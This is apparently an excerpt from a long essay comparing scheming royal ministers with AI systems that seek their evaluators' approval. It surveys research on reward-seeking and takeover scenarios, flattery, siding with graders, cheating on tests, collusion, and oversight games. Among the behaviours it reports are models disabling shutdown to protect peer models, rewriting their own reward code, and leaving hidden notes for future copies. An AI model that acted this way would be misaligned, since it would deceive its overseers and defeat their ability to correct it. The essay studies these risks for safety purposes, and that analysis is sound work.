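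Those percentages still help correct the impression left by the famous stories, because the studies include uneventful reigns as well as dramatic ones. Under primogeniture, five out of six monarchs kept their thrones against domestic enemies, although almost all of them had ministers and generals who knew more than they did about some part of government. But the studies also miss a good deal. Kokkonen and Sundell treat a regent as the servant of the monarch in whose name he rules, so a king whose minister controlled him for thirty years counts as safe. If they had included Japan, many of the emperors whom the Fujiwara controlled would have counted as safe too.

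## Tests of approval-seeking in AI models

Nobody has tested an AI model strong enough to take power from its evaluators, the way the Frankish mayors took it from their kings. Researchers have predicted how such a model would behave and looked for early signs of that behavior in weaker models. They disagree about whether a model that pursues reward for its own sake would be as dangerous as one that pursues it as a means to another goal.

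### Two predictions about a model that wants reward

Cotra's *Without specific countermeasures, the easiest path to transformative AI likely leads to AI takeover* (2022) describes a fictional company, Magma, that trains a model called Alex on many kinds of difficult work and rewards it for whatever human evaluators approve of. The argument assumes that Magma builds the most powerful model it can without pausing, that this kind of training eventually produces a model that can do advanced research by itself, and that Magma takes only obvious precautions against a takeover. Cotra made the first and third assumptions to explore what would happen if nobody made a special effort to prevent a takeover, and did not claim they were true.

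During training, Alex, a hypothetical AI model, learns that its evaluators make mistakes. If the medieval Church had trained Alex, and Alex had worked out that the Earth goes round the Sun, it would have received more reward for keeping quiet. Magma, the company training Alex, can hire more careful evaluators. But even if they never made a mistake, an honest model would only score as well as one that watched for mistakes to exploit, so training would still not favor honesty.

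This does limited harm while Magma's staff can follow Alex's work. Magma then sets hundreds of thousands of copies to work on research, and soon the staff understand very little of what is happening. They can reward Alex only for crude signs of success, such as rising profits. Cotra argues that Alex would eventually earn more reward by taking over whatever determines it. Alex could seize the computer that stores its score if it wants a high number there, or control everything people see if it wants them to believe it is doing well. Either way, it would then have to stop people from undoing the change.

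Whether Alex would attempt a takeover depends on how strong it is relative to its evaluators. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the evaluators give Alex 90 points out of 100 on average, and a takeover would bring it 100 if it succeeded and nothing if it failed. Trying is worthwhile only if the chance of success is above 90%. Alex would therefore keep pleasing its evaluators while it was weak and attempt a takeover once it was strong enough, without any change in what it wanted.

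Cotra expects much the same if Alex wants something other than reward, because the people who control its reward and training could obstruct almost any aim. Some people had told her that a model might have scruples about seizing power, since few humans are psychopaths. She replied that people living under another group's near-absolute control would not have to be psychopaths to rebel.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* makes the best recent case that a model that wants reward would be easier to manage than a schemer. Redwood Research studies how to get safe work out of AI models that people can't trust. The essay covers reward-seekers and some close relatives, such as models that want above all to stay in use. Many of these models would be easy to satisfy, because developers give up almost nothing by awarding a high score. In the example above, the chance of success Alex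 needed would rise to 99% if evaluators gave it 99 points instead of 90.

Cotra pointed out that evaluators can't give the top reward every time, because a model learns nothing from a reward it gets whatever it does. To address this, Redwood Research proposes varying the reward during training and being generous afterwards, when the model is doing useful work. Redwood admits that a satisfied model might work less well.

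A reward-seeker may also care only about the reward for its own task. It would then gain nothing by covering for another copy, so developers could use one copy to monitor another. Unlike a schemer, which can wait, it has a reason to take reward whenever it can, even if people will notice later.

*The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* draws a comparison with a dog whose hunger makes it more obedient while the trainer can see it and controls the food, but less obedient when it is out of sight or has found some spilled food.

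Redwood Research nevertheless agrees with Cotra that a vastly more capable reward-seeker would probably take what it wanted by force. However generous people were, the model could not be sure they would stay generous, so force might become more reliable than trusting them. A model that is satisfied by small rewards is also easy to bribe. Another AI or a hostile group could promise it reward for betraying its developers, much as the Praetorian Guard sold its support in AD 193.

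Both also worry about how developers would respond to early warnings. Cotra expects that if Magma caught and punished Alex for a failed attempt to seize control, Alex would learn to wait for a better opportunity. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers*, an earlier essay, warns that training away visible reward-seekers may leave models that are better at avoiding notice. The two predictions therefore differ mainly about the period before a model is strong enough to win, which is when people can run tests.

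### Flattery and convincing mistakes

The most common kind of approval-seeking in AI models is flattery. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng et al., 2025) compared 11 leading models' responses with people's. The models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, even when the user described deceiving or manipulating someone. If people endorsed 40 out of 100 actions, the models would endorse about 60.

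Cheng and colleagues also ran two experiments, with 1,604 people in total, in which only some participants received flattering responses about a personal conflict. In one experiment, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives. Those who received flattery became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated the responses as better, trusted the model more and were more willing to use it again.

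Park and colleagues had found that flattered chief executives were more confident, but couldn't tell whether the flattery or the confidence came first. Cheng and colleagues varied the flattery themselves, so their experiments show that it can cause misplaced confidence, at least in ordinary users and for a short time. They measured what people said they would do, not whether their relationships suffered. The models in this study kept pleasing their evaluators, and the users' ratings show why training on such ratings could increase flattery.

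Training on human feedback can also make a model's mistakes harder to see. An early study, *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen and colleagues, 2024), trained models this way and then gave people three to ten minutes to judge their answers to programming problems and questions about long texts. After training, the models were better at convincing people that their answers were right, but no better at the tasks. The rate at which people accepted wrong answers rose by about 24% for the questions and 18% for the programs.

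More recently, Mahmoud and colleagues found a similar problem with a weak AI judge, but much less of it with a stronger one. So the effect depends a good deal on how well the evaluator can check the work. Like a false report, a wrong answer that looks right keeps information from the evaluator, but neither study shows that the models knew their answers were wrong. The training may simply have favoured a persuasive style.

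### Siding with the grader

A model that writes what a user likes may be trying to help, or may have learned that such answers score well. Højmark and colleagues found a way to tell these explanations apart by changing what a model believes about its grader, the automated process that scores its work.

They began with questions of taste in programming, such as whether to use single or double quotation marks. They had an AI write thousands of memos, news articles and academic papers from a fictional world in which the grader prefers single marks and users prefer double. They trained one copy of a model on these documents and a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. Then they gave both copies ordinary programming tasks. If each copy uses the marks the grader prefers in its training documents, the model is following the grader's preference over the users'.

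The documents described only what people and graders wanted, not how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to copy. If Højmark and colleagues had instead stated the preferences in each task's instructions, a capable model might have disbelieved the instructions or realised that it was being tested.

The first version of the method changed the model's belief about only one party at a time. It didn't work, because a model that learned that the grader liked a certain style often concluded that everyone else liked it too. Teaching the model that two parties had conflicting preferences solved this. To check the method, the researchers trained one model to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right party, but the model trained to please users leaned slightly towards the grader in three of the four sets of tasks.

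They then applied the method to four stages of a single training run of o3, an OpenAI reasoning model. The run was meant to improve the model's abilities and included no safety training. Across 14 sets of programming tasks, the later versions sided more with the grader, whether its opponent was the users, OpenAI's leadership or a fictional European law. The results changed much less when the conflict was between two of the other parties. If the later versions had simply been better at absorbing documents, the results should have changed in both kinds of conflict. The shift toward the grader was clear in some sets of tasks and uncertain in others.

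In a more serious test than the one on quotation marks, Højmark and colleagues taught one copy of the model that the grader rewarded finishing the task at any cost while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty, and taught another the reverse. Each copy had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

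| Version of the model | Believes the grader rewards finishing the task | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The difference between the two beliefs grew from 16 percentage points to 78. A second test, in which the model could finish its task only by falsifying reports, produced a similar pattern. The late version might therefore seem honest in a safety test because it expected the grader to reward honesty, but lie elsewhere.

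The same figures also give some support to Redwood Research. The late version was easier to influence than the early one, and developers who could convince it that the grader valued honesty would get a more honest model. But a schemer trying to get through training would respond to the grader too. The measure can't distinguish a model that seeks reward as a means from one that seeks it as an end, so it can't show what either would do once the grader no longer influenced it.

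In these tests, the late version kept pleasing the grader, sometimes by hiding information from the supervisor. It also disregarded what it believed users and OpenAI's leadership wanted. It behaved much like a minister who lies to the royal council because only the king can promote him. Such lies don't show that the minister is ready to disregard the king.

Models that had learned to cheat were especially sensitive to the grader. Training by Redwood Research on programming tasks had led two models to alter the tests meant to check their work. For the one based on OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, the average difference in favour of the grader was 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original model. For the one based on the Chinese model Kimi K2.5, the difference rose only from 2 to 15 points. The documents didn't mention the tricks these models had learned, so the training had probably taught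 them something more general about satisfying a grader.

The main result comes from one training run, and most of the tasks were short. The training on fictional documents may have changed the models in other ways, and a more capable model might realise that someone had planted a belief in it. Højmark and colleagues had to adjust the method a good deal before it worked reliably, so a result of zero on a new model would not mean much.

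### Why varied training might encourage reward-seeking

Højmark and colleagues expect reward-seeking to grow as developers train models for longer, because working out what the grader rewards earns high scores in many settings. The same reasoning suggests that more varied training might favour reward-seeking, even without more computing power.

Training on more kinds of task could favor a general habit of working out what the grader wants over tricks that each work on only one kind. As a crude illustration, suppose a company runs 1,000 rounds of training. If every round uses the same kind of task, a trick specific to that task and the general habit each have 1,000 chances to earn reward. If the company spreads the rounds evenly over 100 kinds of task, each trick has only 10 chances, but the general habit still has 1,000.

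A general habit of doing what the developers intend would also have 1,000 chances. It would fall behind only when the grader rewarded something else, so variety alone doesn't determine whether a model becomes honest or reward-seeking. The simulated training in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* supports this reading. It illustrates the Price equation, which biologists use to calculate how fast a trait spreads based on how closely it correlates with reproductive success. With reward in place of reproduction, the equation also predicts that traits that tend to accompany failure will decline, as they did in the simulation. Honesty could spread this way too, if graders seldom rewarded a lie more than the truth.

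### Cheating on tests

If training steadily increased reward-seeking in models, we might expect the most capable models to cheat the most. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a July 2026 report by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports cheating in all of AISI's tests of what models can do. In its cybersecurity tests, a model has to find a hidden piece of text by a permitted route. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports that all five models, from OpenAI and Anthropic, used shortcuts or forbidden actions, and gives a rate of 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

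Højmark and colleagues note that in June 2026 METR, an organisation that tests AI models, detected more cheating by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had examined with the same set-up. The model used its interim submissions to extract information about the hidden tests that would grade its work. One result can't establish a trend, and how often a model cheats depends on more than its ability.

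A low cheating rate can have several causes. Developers may have trained the model not to cheat, or the model may be able to do the task honestly. It may also recognise that it is being tested, or cheat in ways that the testers miss. Jacob and Levitt's method missed most of the artificial cheating they scattered across pupils' answer sheets, and a capable model might scatter its cheating in the same way. The American standards agency NIST has warned that cheating may become a bigger problem if more capable models also get better at finding new ways to cheat. Developers and testers have also reported models that concealed misconduct or evaded monitoring.

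Most of this cheating makes a failure look like a success, so it belongs in the same category as hiding or filtering information. How often a model does this depends partly on its training, as seen in the two models that learned to alter their tests. Test results are weaker evidence of what a model would do if it were confident that nobody could catch it.

### How well weaker overseers cope

*Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek et al., 2025) estimates how often a weaker model could successfully oversee a stronger one, based on four games played by language models. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the player who is secretly killing them. In a debate, two models argue opposite sides of a question, and a judge must choose the correct side. In the third game, the overseer inspects a program for a flaw that its opponent may have hidden. In the fourth, an AI in a simulated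 company tries to escape while another tries to contain it.

Engels and colleagues rated the players as chess organisations do. If the opponent's rating is *d* points higher, the overseer's chance of winning is 1 / (1 + 10^(*d*/400)). This is 50% when they are level, 9% when the opponent leads by 400 points and 1% when it leads by 800. Engels and colleagues gave each model separate ratings as an overseer and as an opponent, then compared these with its general rating on Chatbot Arena, a website that ranks models by users' votes. That rating measures approval, so it is an imperfect guide to ability.

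Many developers hope to oversee much stronger models in steps, with a trusted model checking a slightly stronger one, which then checks one stronger still. Every step has to succeed, so extra steps help only if the overseer has a good chance at each. Suppose the strongest model is 400 points above the first overseer, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill at both overseeing and being overseen. If the oversight game favours neither side, the overseer has a 9% chance of winning directly. Adding a model halfway between them creates two steps, each with a 24% chance of success, which lowers the overall chance to 6%. But if overseers have a 400-point head start, the direct chance is 50%, and two steps with a 76% chance each raise it to 58%.

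Engels and colleagues calculated the best number of steps for each game. For a general gap of 400 points, they estimated that oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in the inspection of programs and 9.4% in the escape game. The debate figure is little better than chance, because a judge who guessed would be right half the time. Success rates generally fell as the gap widened.

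In every game except program inspection, greater general ability improved the overseer's play more than its opponent's. The prospects for oversight therefore depend on the kind of work as well as the size of the gap in ability, and developers may be able to choose ways of checking that favour the overseer.

Engels and colleagues told the opponents to try to win, so the games tested ability, not inclination. Persuading a debate judge is a way of pleasing an evaluator, Mafia and the hidden-flaws game involve hiding information, and the escape game is closest to disregarding an evaluator. But another AI decided what happened in the escape game, so a model could "escape" by describing a clever plan it could not have carried out. The models date from early 2025 or before, and real oversight might use better tools than these games allowed.

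### Responses that tests have not shown

In these studies, models almost always chose to please evaluators or hide information from them. The closest a model came to controlling an evaluator was in Anthropic's *Sycophancy to subterfuge* (2024), which tested a much older model. Anthropic trained it on a series of tasks that rewarded flattery at first and then more serious kinds of gaming. It then gave the model a chance it had not had in training, to rewrite the program that calculated its reward. The model did so in well under 1% of trials. This shows that a habit of gaming can spread to the source of the reward, but the training deliberately encouraged gaming, and the researchers could still switch the model off.

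None of these studies recorded a model arranging for a more lenient evaluator, replacing an evaluator, or disregarding one that still controlled its reward. They also gave no model a real chance to take lasting control of the people who train it. Models may have no tendency to do these things, or they may not yet be able to.

If current models behave well only because they are unable to do otherwise, their good behaviour is little evidence of how more capable models would use a large advantage. Sejanus's years of loyal service likewise gave Tiberius little evidence of what he would do with the Guard behind him. Developers have begun to assess this danger. According to *Making sense of the misalignment risk model*, Anthropic's risk report of August 2026 examines three possible sources of catastrophe, including a model acting against people's intentions in high-stakes settings.

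More of the usual tests may not settle the matter. Cotra expected developers to train away bad behaviour and then find less and less of it. Optimists would conclude that the training had worked, and pessimists that the models had learned how to pass the tests. Nobody can safely find out who is right by giving a model a real chance to overthrow its evaluators.

Redwood Research has proposed a partial substitute called an honest test. Developers would offer a model real control over its own reward on an isolated computer and tell it truthfully what they were doing. A model that wanted only immediate reward should accept, even if it knew the developers might then decide not to use the model. A schemer would probably refuse and wait. The test works only if the model believes the offer, and developers who punished models for accepting would soon teach them to refuse.

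## Where the comparison fails for AI far more capable than its overseers

For now, the main evidence about agents with a real chance to overthrow their evaluators comes from people. A model far more capable than its overseers would differ from those people in several ways, some of which would make it more dangerous than a courtier and at least one of which would make it less dangerous.

### A much larger gap

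Sejanus knew more than the emperor Tiberius about what was happening in Rome, but Tiberius was capable of following his thinking. Rulers who can't judge a minister themselves can usually find someone else to do it. When Tiberius grew suspicious of Sejanus, he could turn to Macro, who understood soldiers and intrigue about as well as Sejanus did.

Suppose a dishonest minister has an 80% chance of fooling any one of ten experienced rivals. If they judge separately, he fools all ten only about 11% of the time. An AI that fooled each person 99.9% of the time would fool all ten 99% of the time. A thousand people would catch it more often than not, but only if they made different mistakes. People with the same mental limits tend to miss the same things.

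As far as anyone knows, nothing has ever been vastly more capable than people in the ways that matter here. Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, calls this the "first contact problem" in *High-level hopes for AI alignment* (2022). He compares preparing for such AI to preparing to meet extraterrestrials, and adds that this barely counts as an analogy.

The best reply is that judging work is often easier than doing it. A poor chess player can see that he has lost to a grandmaster. But he may not know which move lost him the game, and if the grandmaster were advising him, he couldn't tell good advice from bad until the game was over. The gap in ability therefore makes AI more worrying than any courtier mainly in work whose results are slow to appear or hard to interpret.

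### Who carries out the orders

A human usurper needs helpers, who may refuse. In *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741), the Scottish philosopher David Hume was surprised at how easily a few people govern many, since "Force is always on the side of the governed". He concluded that all government rests on opinion. An emperor of Rome might drive his unarmed subjects like animals, but he had to lead his Praetorian Guard like men, by what they believed.

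The beliefs Hume had in mind are that the government benefits people, that its rulers have a right to power and that owners have a right to their property. Fear can't replace these beliefs, because a tyrant alone can hurt only a few people, and those who fear him really fear the others who will obey him. This helps explain why Zhao Gao failed when officials who had lied for him would not accept him as emperor, and why Pippin is said to have asked for the pope's approval even though he already led the Frankish armies.

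An AI that ran weapons, factories and police through copies of itself might not need anyone's approval. Even an obedient AI could remove the protection that exists when people in power need others to cooperate. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* points out that governments are accountable partly because civil servants and soldiers can refuse orders or stall. If AI systems replace those people and do exactly what they are told, a leader who wants to stage a coup has fewer people to persuade.

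For now, AI is closer to the courtier's position because it depends on people to make its chips and maintain its power supply. To take control, a model would have to pay, persuade or deceive a great many of them. Governments can also keep people in the posts where a refusal matters most. The danger grows as governments hand those posts to machines, but they can see this change as they make it, which isn't true of most of the other differences between AI and human approval-seekers.

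Hume also argued that a class can own much of a country for centuries without governing it if the constitution gives it no part in government, because people are attached to the old arrangement. A class with even a small part can gradually enlarge it, as the House of Commons did in England. Christiano feared that AI systems would save up ordinary earnings and turn them into influence. If Hume was right, their ability to do so would depend a good deal on whether the law had already given them some recognised authority, such as the power to direct companies or decide legal claims.

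### Pride and the wish for a high score

Most people in the human cases wanted approval for what it brought them. Yet many still behaved fairly well when approval brought them little. For example, auditors found no corruption in most of the money that Brazil's final-term mayors handled.

Steven Byrnes, who studies how to make brain-like AI safe, has an account of human motives that might explain this. His *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026) describes the brain as rewarding some experiences and punishing others, somewhat as training does with a model. "Approval Reward" is the pleasure you feel when someone you like or admire thinks well of you, and the displeasure when they think badly of you. Just imagining their reaction can set it off, so people can care how they would look to an absent friend, to Jesus or even to a cartoon character. In time they come to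 take pride in being a certain kind of person, and someone who is proud of being honest has a reason to tell the truth even when nobody could catch them lying.

Rewarding an AI whenever a person approves of it would not necessarily produce this kind of pride. The AI is honest on some of these occasions and only seems honest on others. Approval is the one thing they all have in common, so the AI may learn to seek approval. Byrnes also expects seeming honest to be easier to learn than being honest, because it affects the person's reaction more directly.

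Byrnes debates whether pride would survive a great advantage in power. When he is tempted to lie, he pictures someone finding him out. A vastly superior AI might form plans so unlikely to be discovered that it never pictured being caught, and then nothing would restrain it. Some of his colleagues think people mostly want prestige. An AI with that motive might brainwash everyone into adoring it.

But Byrnes says he dreads being caught in a lie, even by someone who wouldn't much mind, and is hardly bothered by annoying people when he is sure he is right. He seems to care more about being honest and correct than about what the other person thinks. He also mentions Lee Kuan Yew, who held great power in Singapore for 30 years and, in Byrnes's view, stayed fairly sane and humble.

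One man's introspection and one statesman's career are weak evidence, and the brain mechanism is still a hypothesis. The experiment with Swiss students suggests the opposite, since leaders whose power grew were less likely to keep to the standard most of them had endorsed. Pride may restrain many people but weaken as they gain power. Byrnes concludes that some motives could survive an extreme imbalance, but only if designers set them up correctly.

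Byrnes has a tentative idea of how an AI might come to take pride in being honest. A man might become a proud wine expert because his friends admire wine experts, or because he loves wine and so comes to admire others who know about it. Byrnes thinks the second route is more promising for AI. An AI that hated being confused might come to admire people who find things out and explain them honestly, and then take pride in doing the same. He admits that the plan looks convoluted and might not hold up under new conditions. The AI would also have to care about people's feelings, and it might be as indifferent to human welfare as most people are to the welfare of bacteria.

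Today's language models may be more like people than the AI that Byrnes has in mind. In *Foom & Doom 2*, he claims that a language model nearly always gives a response because a person would have given it in similar circumstances, whereas an AI modelled on the brain would give it as part of a plan that past rewards had made it want to carry out. If he is right, language models may have absorbed some human pride and shame from the text they learned to predict. But developers now also train them heavily on rewards, and Højmark and colleagues found that later versions of o3 sided more with the grader. The human record is therefore less reassuring the more a model's abilities come from reward rather than imitation.

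### Rivals and copies

Courtiers watch each other because one man's disgrace is often another's promotion, as Sejanus's fall was for Macro. A king can therefore learn a lot from their quarrels that he wouldn't observe himself. A company that runs thousands of copies of one model may have no such quarrels to learn from. If one copy would deceive its evaluator in a certain situation, the copy checking its work might well do the same.

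Eric Drexler, an engineer known for nanotechnology, thinks designers can create the rivalry themselves. In *AI Safety Without Trusting AI*, he argues that collusion is easiest among a few similar systems that communicate freely and deal with each other repeatedly. It is much harder among many different systems with opposing goals and little contact, especially if a single defector can ruin the plot. He would have some systems propose plans and others compete to find faults in them, while people made the choices. The systems would treat each case as new, so they would have no past favours to repay.

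Sceptics answer that if 20 systems far cleverer than people could all gain by cooperating, they would probably find a way that the designers had not foreseen. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, describe one way already known to game theorists. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players do well if both cooperate, but each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does. Two people who will never meet again therefore have reason to betray each other, but programs that can read each other's code can cooperate even in a single encounter. Each might follow the rule "cooperate if the other program is identical to me, and otherwise betray it". Neither gains by changing its rule, because the programs would then differ and the other would betray it. So limiting AI systems to a single encounter may not stop collusion unless designers also prevent them from reading each other's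 code.

Collusion doesn't always require a clever plan. Hadfield and Koh cite studies in which separate pricing programs kept prices above the competitive level, in experiments and in real markets. One suggested explanation is that the programs stopped testing strategies such as undercutting each other too early.

Language models have protected each other without being told to, whereas a courtier would more often have welcomed another's removal. *Peer-Preservation in Frontier Models* (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers told each model only about its past dealings with another model, then gave it a task that put the other at risk of shutdown. All eight sometimes acted to protect the other model, such as by putting errors in their answers or disabling the shutdown process. They did this even when they recognised that the other model had been uncooperative,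 but more often when it had been helpful, in up to 99% of trials. The researchers suggested to Fortune (2026) that models may have learned a protective instinct from human writing, or may have a general aversion to harming other agents.

The evidence on collusion is partly reassuring. In *Colosseum*, Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues (2026) gave groups of AI agents a secret channel and found that most models showed some tendency to collude. But the agents often planned to collude and then chose actions that didn't fit the plan. More capable agents might be better at carrying out such plans.

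Even without colluding, models can fail together if they make the same mistakes. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) developed a way to measure this in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. Two models that are each right 90% of the time will, by chance alone, both be right or both be wrong on 82% of questions (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). If they match on 91%, which is halfway between chance and perfect agreement, their score on a standard measure is 0.5. Goel and colleagues refined that measure to account for which wrong answers the models choose and how confident they are.

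Goel and colleagues then had nine models mark the answers of many others. The judges favoured models that resembled them, even after the researchers adjusted for those models' accuracy. For example, a large model from Alibaba's Qwen family marked 71% of a smaller Qwen model's answers correct, compared with 67% for a Llama model from Meta, although the Llama model scored higher on multiple-choice versions of the questions, 51% to 41%. The researchers also found that models' mistakes became more alike as the models became more capable.

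It might help to examine models' internal activity instead of their written answers. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) tried this with 15 models from five families, using simple detectors called probes. The share of false claims that both models in a pair accepted fell from 13.3% with written answers to 9.1% with probes, but only because the probes were more accurate. Their errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers, at 0.28 compared with 0.25. Two checkers that each accept 20% of false claims will both accept 4% of them if their errors are independent, but about 8% if the correlation is 0.25.

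Competing AI systems would keep each other in check, as rival courtiers did, only if each gained by exposing the others and could see faults that the others missed, and only if people could confirm what they reported. Karnofsky imagines Cotra's eight-year-old heir getting the job candidates to criticise each other, so that the child only has to verify basic facts. The child could verify an accusation such as "this contract goes to his brother's firm", but not "this strategy will fail in ten years". It also matters who rewards the critics. Competition made rating agencies more lenient because the issuers chose between them.

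### Tools no king had

Developers can do something like reading a model's thoughts, and they can test roughly how it would behave in a thousand versions of the same week. A king had neither ability, though he could question a minister, spy on him or dismiss him. This difference is the best reason to think AI may be less dangerous than the human cases suggest.

Developers can easily test an AI many times, whereas Tiberius could not run repeated, separate tests of Sejanus. Hadfield and Koh also point out that experimenters can make the stakes for an AI match those it will face in real use, which is rarely possible with people. Suppose a model would betray its developers in one out of every 1,000 cases of a certain kind. If they run 3,000 separate trials of that kind, they have about a 95% chance of seeing at least one betrayal.

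Controlling a model's memory may also help. Suppose a model gets the same chance to betray its developers 100 times, and 99 of these are tests. It can't remember earlier occasions or tell which one is real. Betrayal gains it 100 on the real occasion but loses it 5 on each test. On average, betrayal would lose it about 4, so it behaves well every time. If it could recognise the real occasion, it would behave well in the 99 tests and then betray its developers. This is a serious possibility, since models can often tell tests from real use. A model may also find ways around its lack of memory. Hadfield and Koh mention a safety test in which Claude expected to lose its memory and tried to leave hidden notes for its future selves.

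Developers can also try to inspect a model's "digital brain". Karnofsky distinguishes basic mind-reading, which would show whether a model was lying or had strange aims, from understanding its thinking in detail and from being able to rewrite it. In 2022 he put the chance of achieving the basic kind at about even if very powerful AI arrived in less than ten years. He also warned that if developers keep rejecting models whose inner workings look dangerous, they may end up with one whose inner workings only look safe, though he thought this would be much harder for a model than ordinary deception.

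These tools depend to different degrees on understanding what the model does. Retraining depends on it most, because a developer who can't tell good answers from bad ones doesn't know which to reward. Researchers need examples of known lies to build a lie detector, and the detector may not work on kinds of lies they have never recognised.

Overseers need less expertise to run repeated tests, and repetition improves Plutarch's test for flatterers, which is to pretend to change one's mind. A developer who knows nothing about canals can tell 500 copies of a model that he favours a northern route and another 500 that he favours a southern one, and no copy can discover what he told the others. If each group recommends the route he claimed to favour, the model is flattering him. But this test can't reveal a falsehood that all 1,000 copies tell him.

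Another option is to limit what the model cares about or understands. Karnofsky suggests building AI that cares only about the next few hours, or that can do technical research but doesn't understand human psychology. A king could choose a less able vizier, but he couldn't create one who was brilliant at taxation and didn't understand intrigue. Karnofsky expects AI without such limits to be more useful in the end, so this protection depends on developers' willingness to give up some usefulness.

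### What would expose a false result

Many human deceptions came to light because something outside the deceiver's control contradicted them. Borrowers defaulted on the mortgages behind AAA securities, and people starved in places where officials had reported record harvests. Sometimes accomplices talked. The cyclist Lance Armstrong, Karnofsky's example of an agent who seemed to behave well, appeared unusually clean until former teammates testified that he had used banned drugs.

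An error in work that no human can judge might not come to light in any of these ways, or might do so too late. A false harvest report leads to hunger within about a year. A flaw in the design of a more powerful AI might do no visible harm until that AI was in charge of something important and people could no longer correct it.

A machine can judge some kinds of work. A mathematician or an AI can write a proof in a formal language, in which every step must follow from earlier ones by fixed rules. A computer program then checks each step and rejects the proof if any breaks a rule. The result doesn't depend on who wrote the proof, whether they were honest, or whether any person could follow the argument. A simpler example is finding two large prime numbers whose product is a given number. The search may take enormous effort, but anyone with a computer can multiply the two numbers to check the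 answer.

With this kind of checking, people don't have to judge whether a proof is valid, but they still have to decide what it should prove. Suppose a developer asks an AI for a program that sorts a list, with a proof that the output will always be in ascending order. The AI supplies a program that discards the list and returns an empty one. The proof is valid because an empty list is never out of order. The developer should also have required the output to contain the same items as the input. That mistake is easy to spot, but nobody knows how to state in a formal language that a policy will leave people better off. An AI might also exploit a fault in the checking program, so designers try to keep the program's essential part small enough for people to examine.

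| Work by an AI | What could expose an error | What people must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Prime factors of a large number | Multiplication | Almost nothing |
| A formal proof | A proof-checking program | Whether the statement says what they meant |
| A faster program | Running it on varied cases | Whether the cases cover what matters |
| A weather forecast | Tomorrow's weather | Whether past accuracy will continue |
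| A plan to keep a stronger AI safe | Perhaps only its failure | Nearly everything |

The last kind of work is among the most important. Byrnes notes that experts on AI safety constantly disagree about which plans would work, so some of them must find mistaken plans convincing. A comment under *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* imagines a company that asks a vastly superior AI for a plan to stop a rival's dangerous system, and grades the plan by how it sounds. The company would get a plan that sounds good, whether or not it would work. *The case for satiating cheaply satisfied AI preferences* proposes satisfying an AI's desire for reward in advance, so that it can focus on the problem instead of the grade. That would help only if the AI also wanted to solve the problem.

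People can make parts of such work easier to check by asking for a formal proof of one component, or for predictions that would come true within a month if the plan's reasoning were sound. An AI that made many surprising and correct predictions would deserve more trust than one that only argued well. But it could still predict honestly while people were checking and deceive them on the one question they had no way to check.

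### The deceptions nobody found

Historians and economists can study only the deceptions that somebody discovered. Jacob and Levitt's method caught crude cheating more reliably than careful cheating. If 100 teachers had cheated crudely and another 100 carefully, it would have caught about 60 of the crude cheats and 34 of the careful ones. A researcher who counted only those caught would conclude that nearly two-thirds of cheats were crude, when half were. If a third group of 100 escaped detection 99% of the time, only one of them would be counted.

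Chroniclers also preferred writing about treacherous ministers to writing about faithful ones, so the record may exaggerate how many agents betray their evaluators and understate how well the most skilful ones do it. Underestimating that skill is the more dangerous error when an AI is far more capable than people.

Random audits, like those in Brazil and Gujarat, reduce this problem, so their results are a better guide than collections of scandals. But even in a random audit, auditors can find only what they recognise, and these auditors were looking for rigged contracts and air pollution, which they knew how to identify.

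### What carries over from the human cases

Findings that depend on the agent being human, or on other people being able to restrain it, don't apply to an AI far more capable than its overseers. For example, how often ministers and rivals deposed kings depended partly on nobles with their own soldiers, who helped protect the throne. Brazil's final-term mayors may have shown restraint because they felt pride or feared the courts.

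Findings about the evaluator's own position apply much better to highly capable AI. In Prendergast's model, the better a worker can guess a superior's opinion, the less the superior learns from the worker's report, and this is equally true if the worker is a machine. Auditors in Gujarat reported falsely while the factories they audited chose and paid them. A developer who let a model help choose or train its own judge would be giving up the same kind of independence. Agreement between evaluators, whether rating agencies or AI judges, is weak evidence if they compete for the same customer or make the same mistakes.

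Good behaviour under supervision is also still weak evidence of how an agent would behave without it, and a more capable agent could keep up the appearance for longer than Wang Mang did. Overseers can come to depend on an AI just as they can on people. Arthur Andersen kept Enron as a client despite its own partners' worries, and a company that could no longer operate without its AI would find it even harder to act on its doubts.
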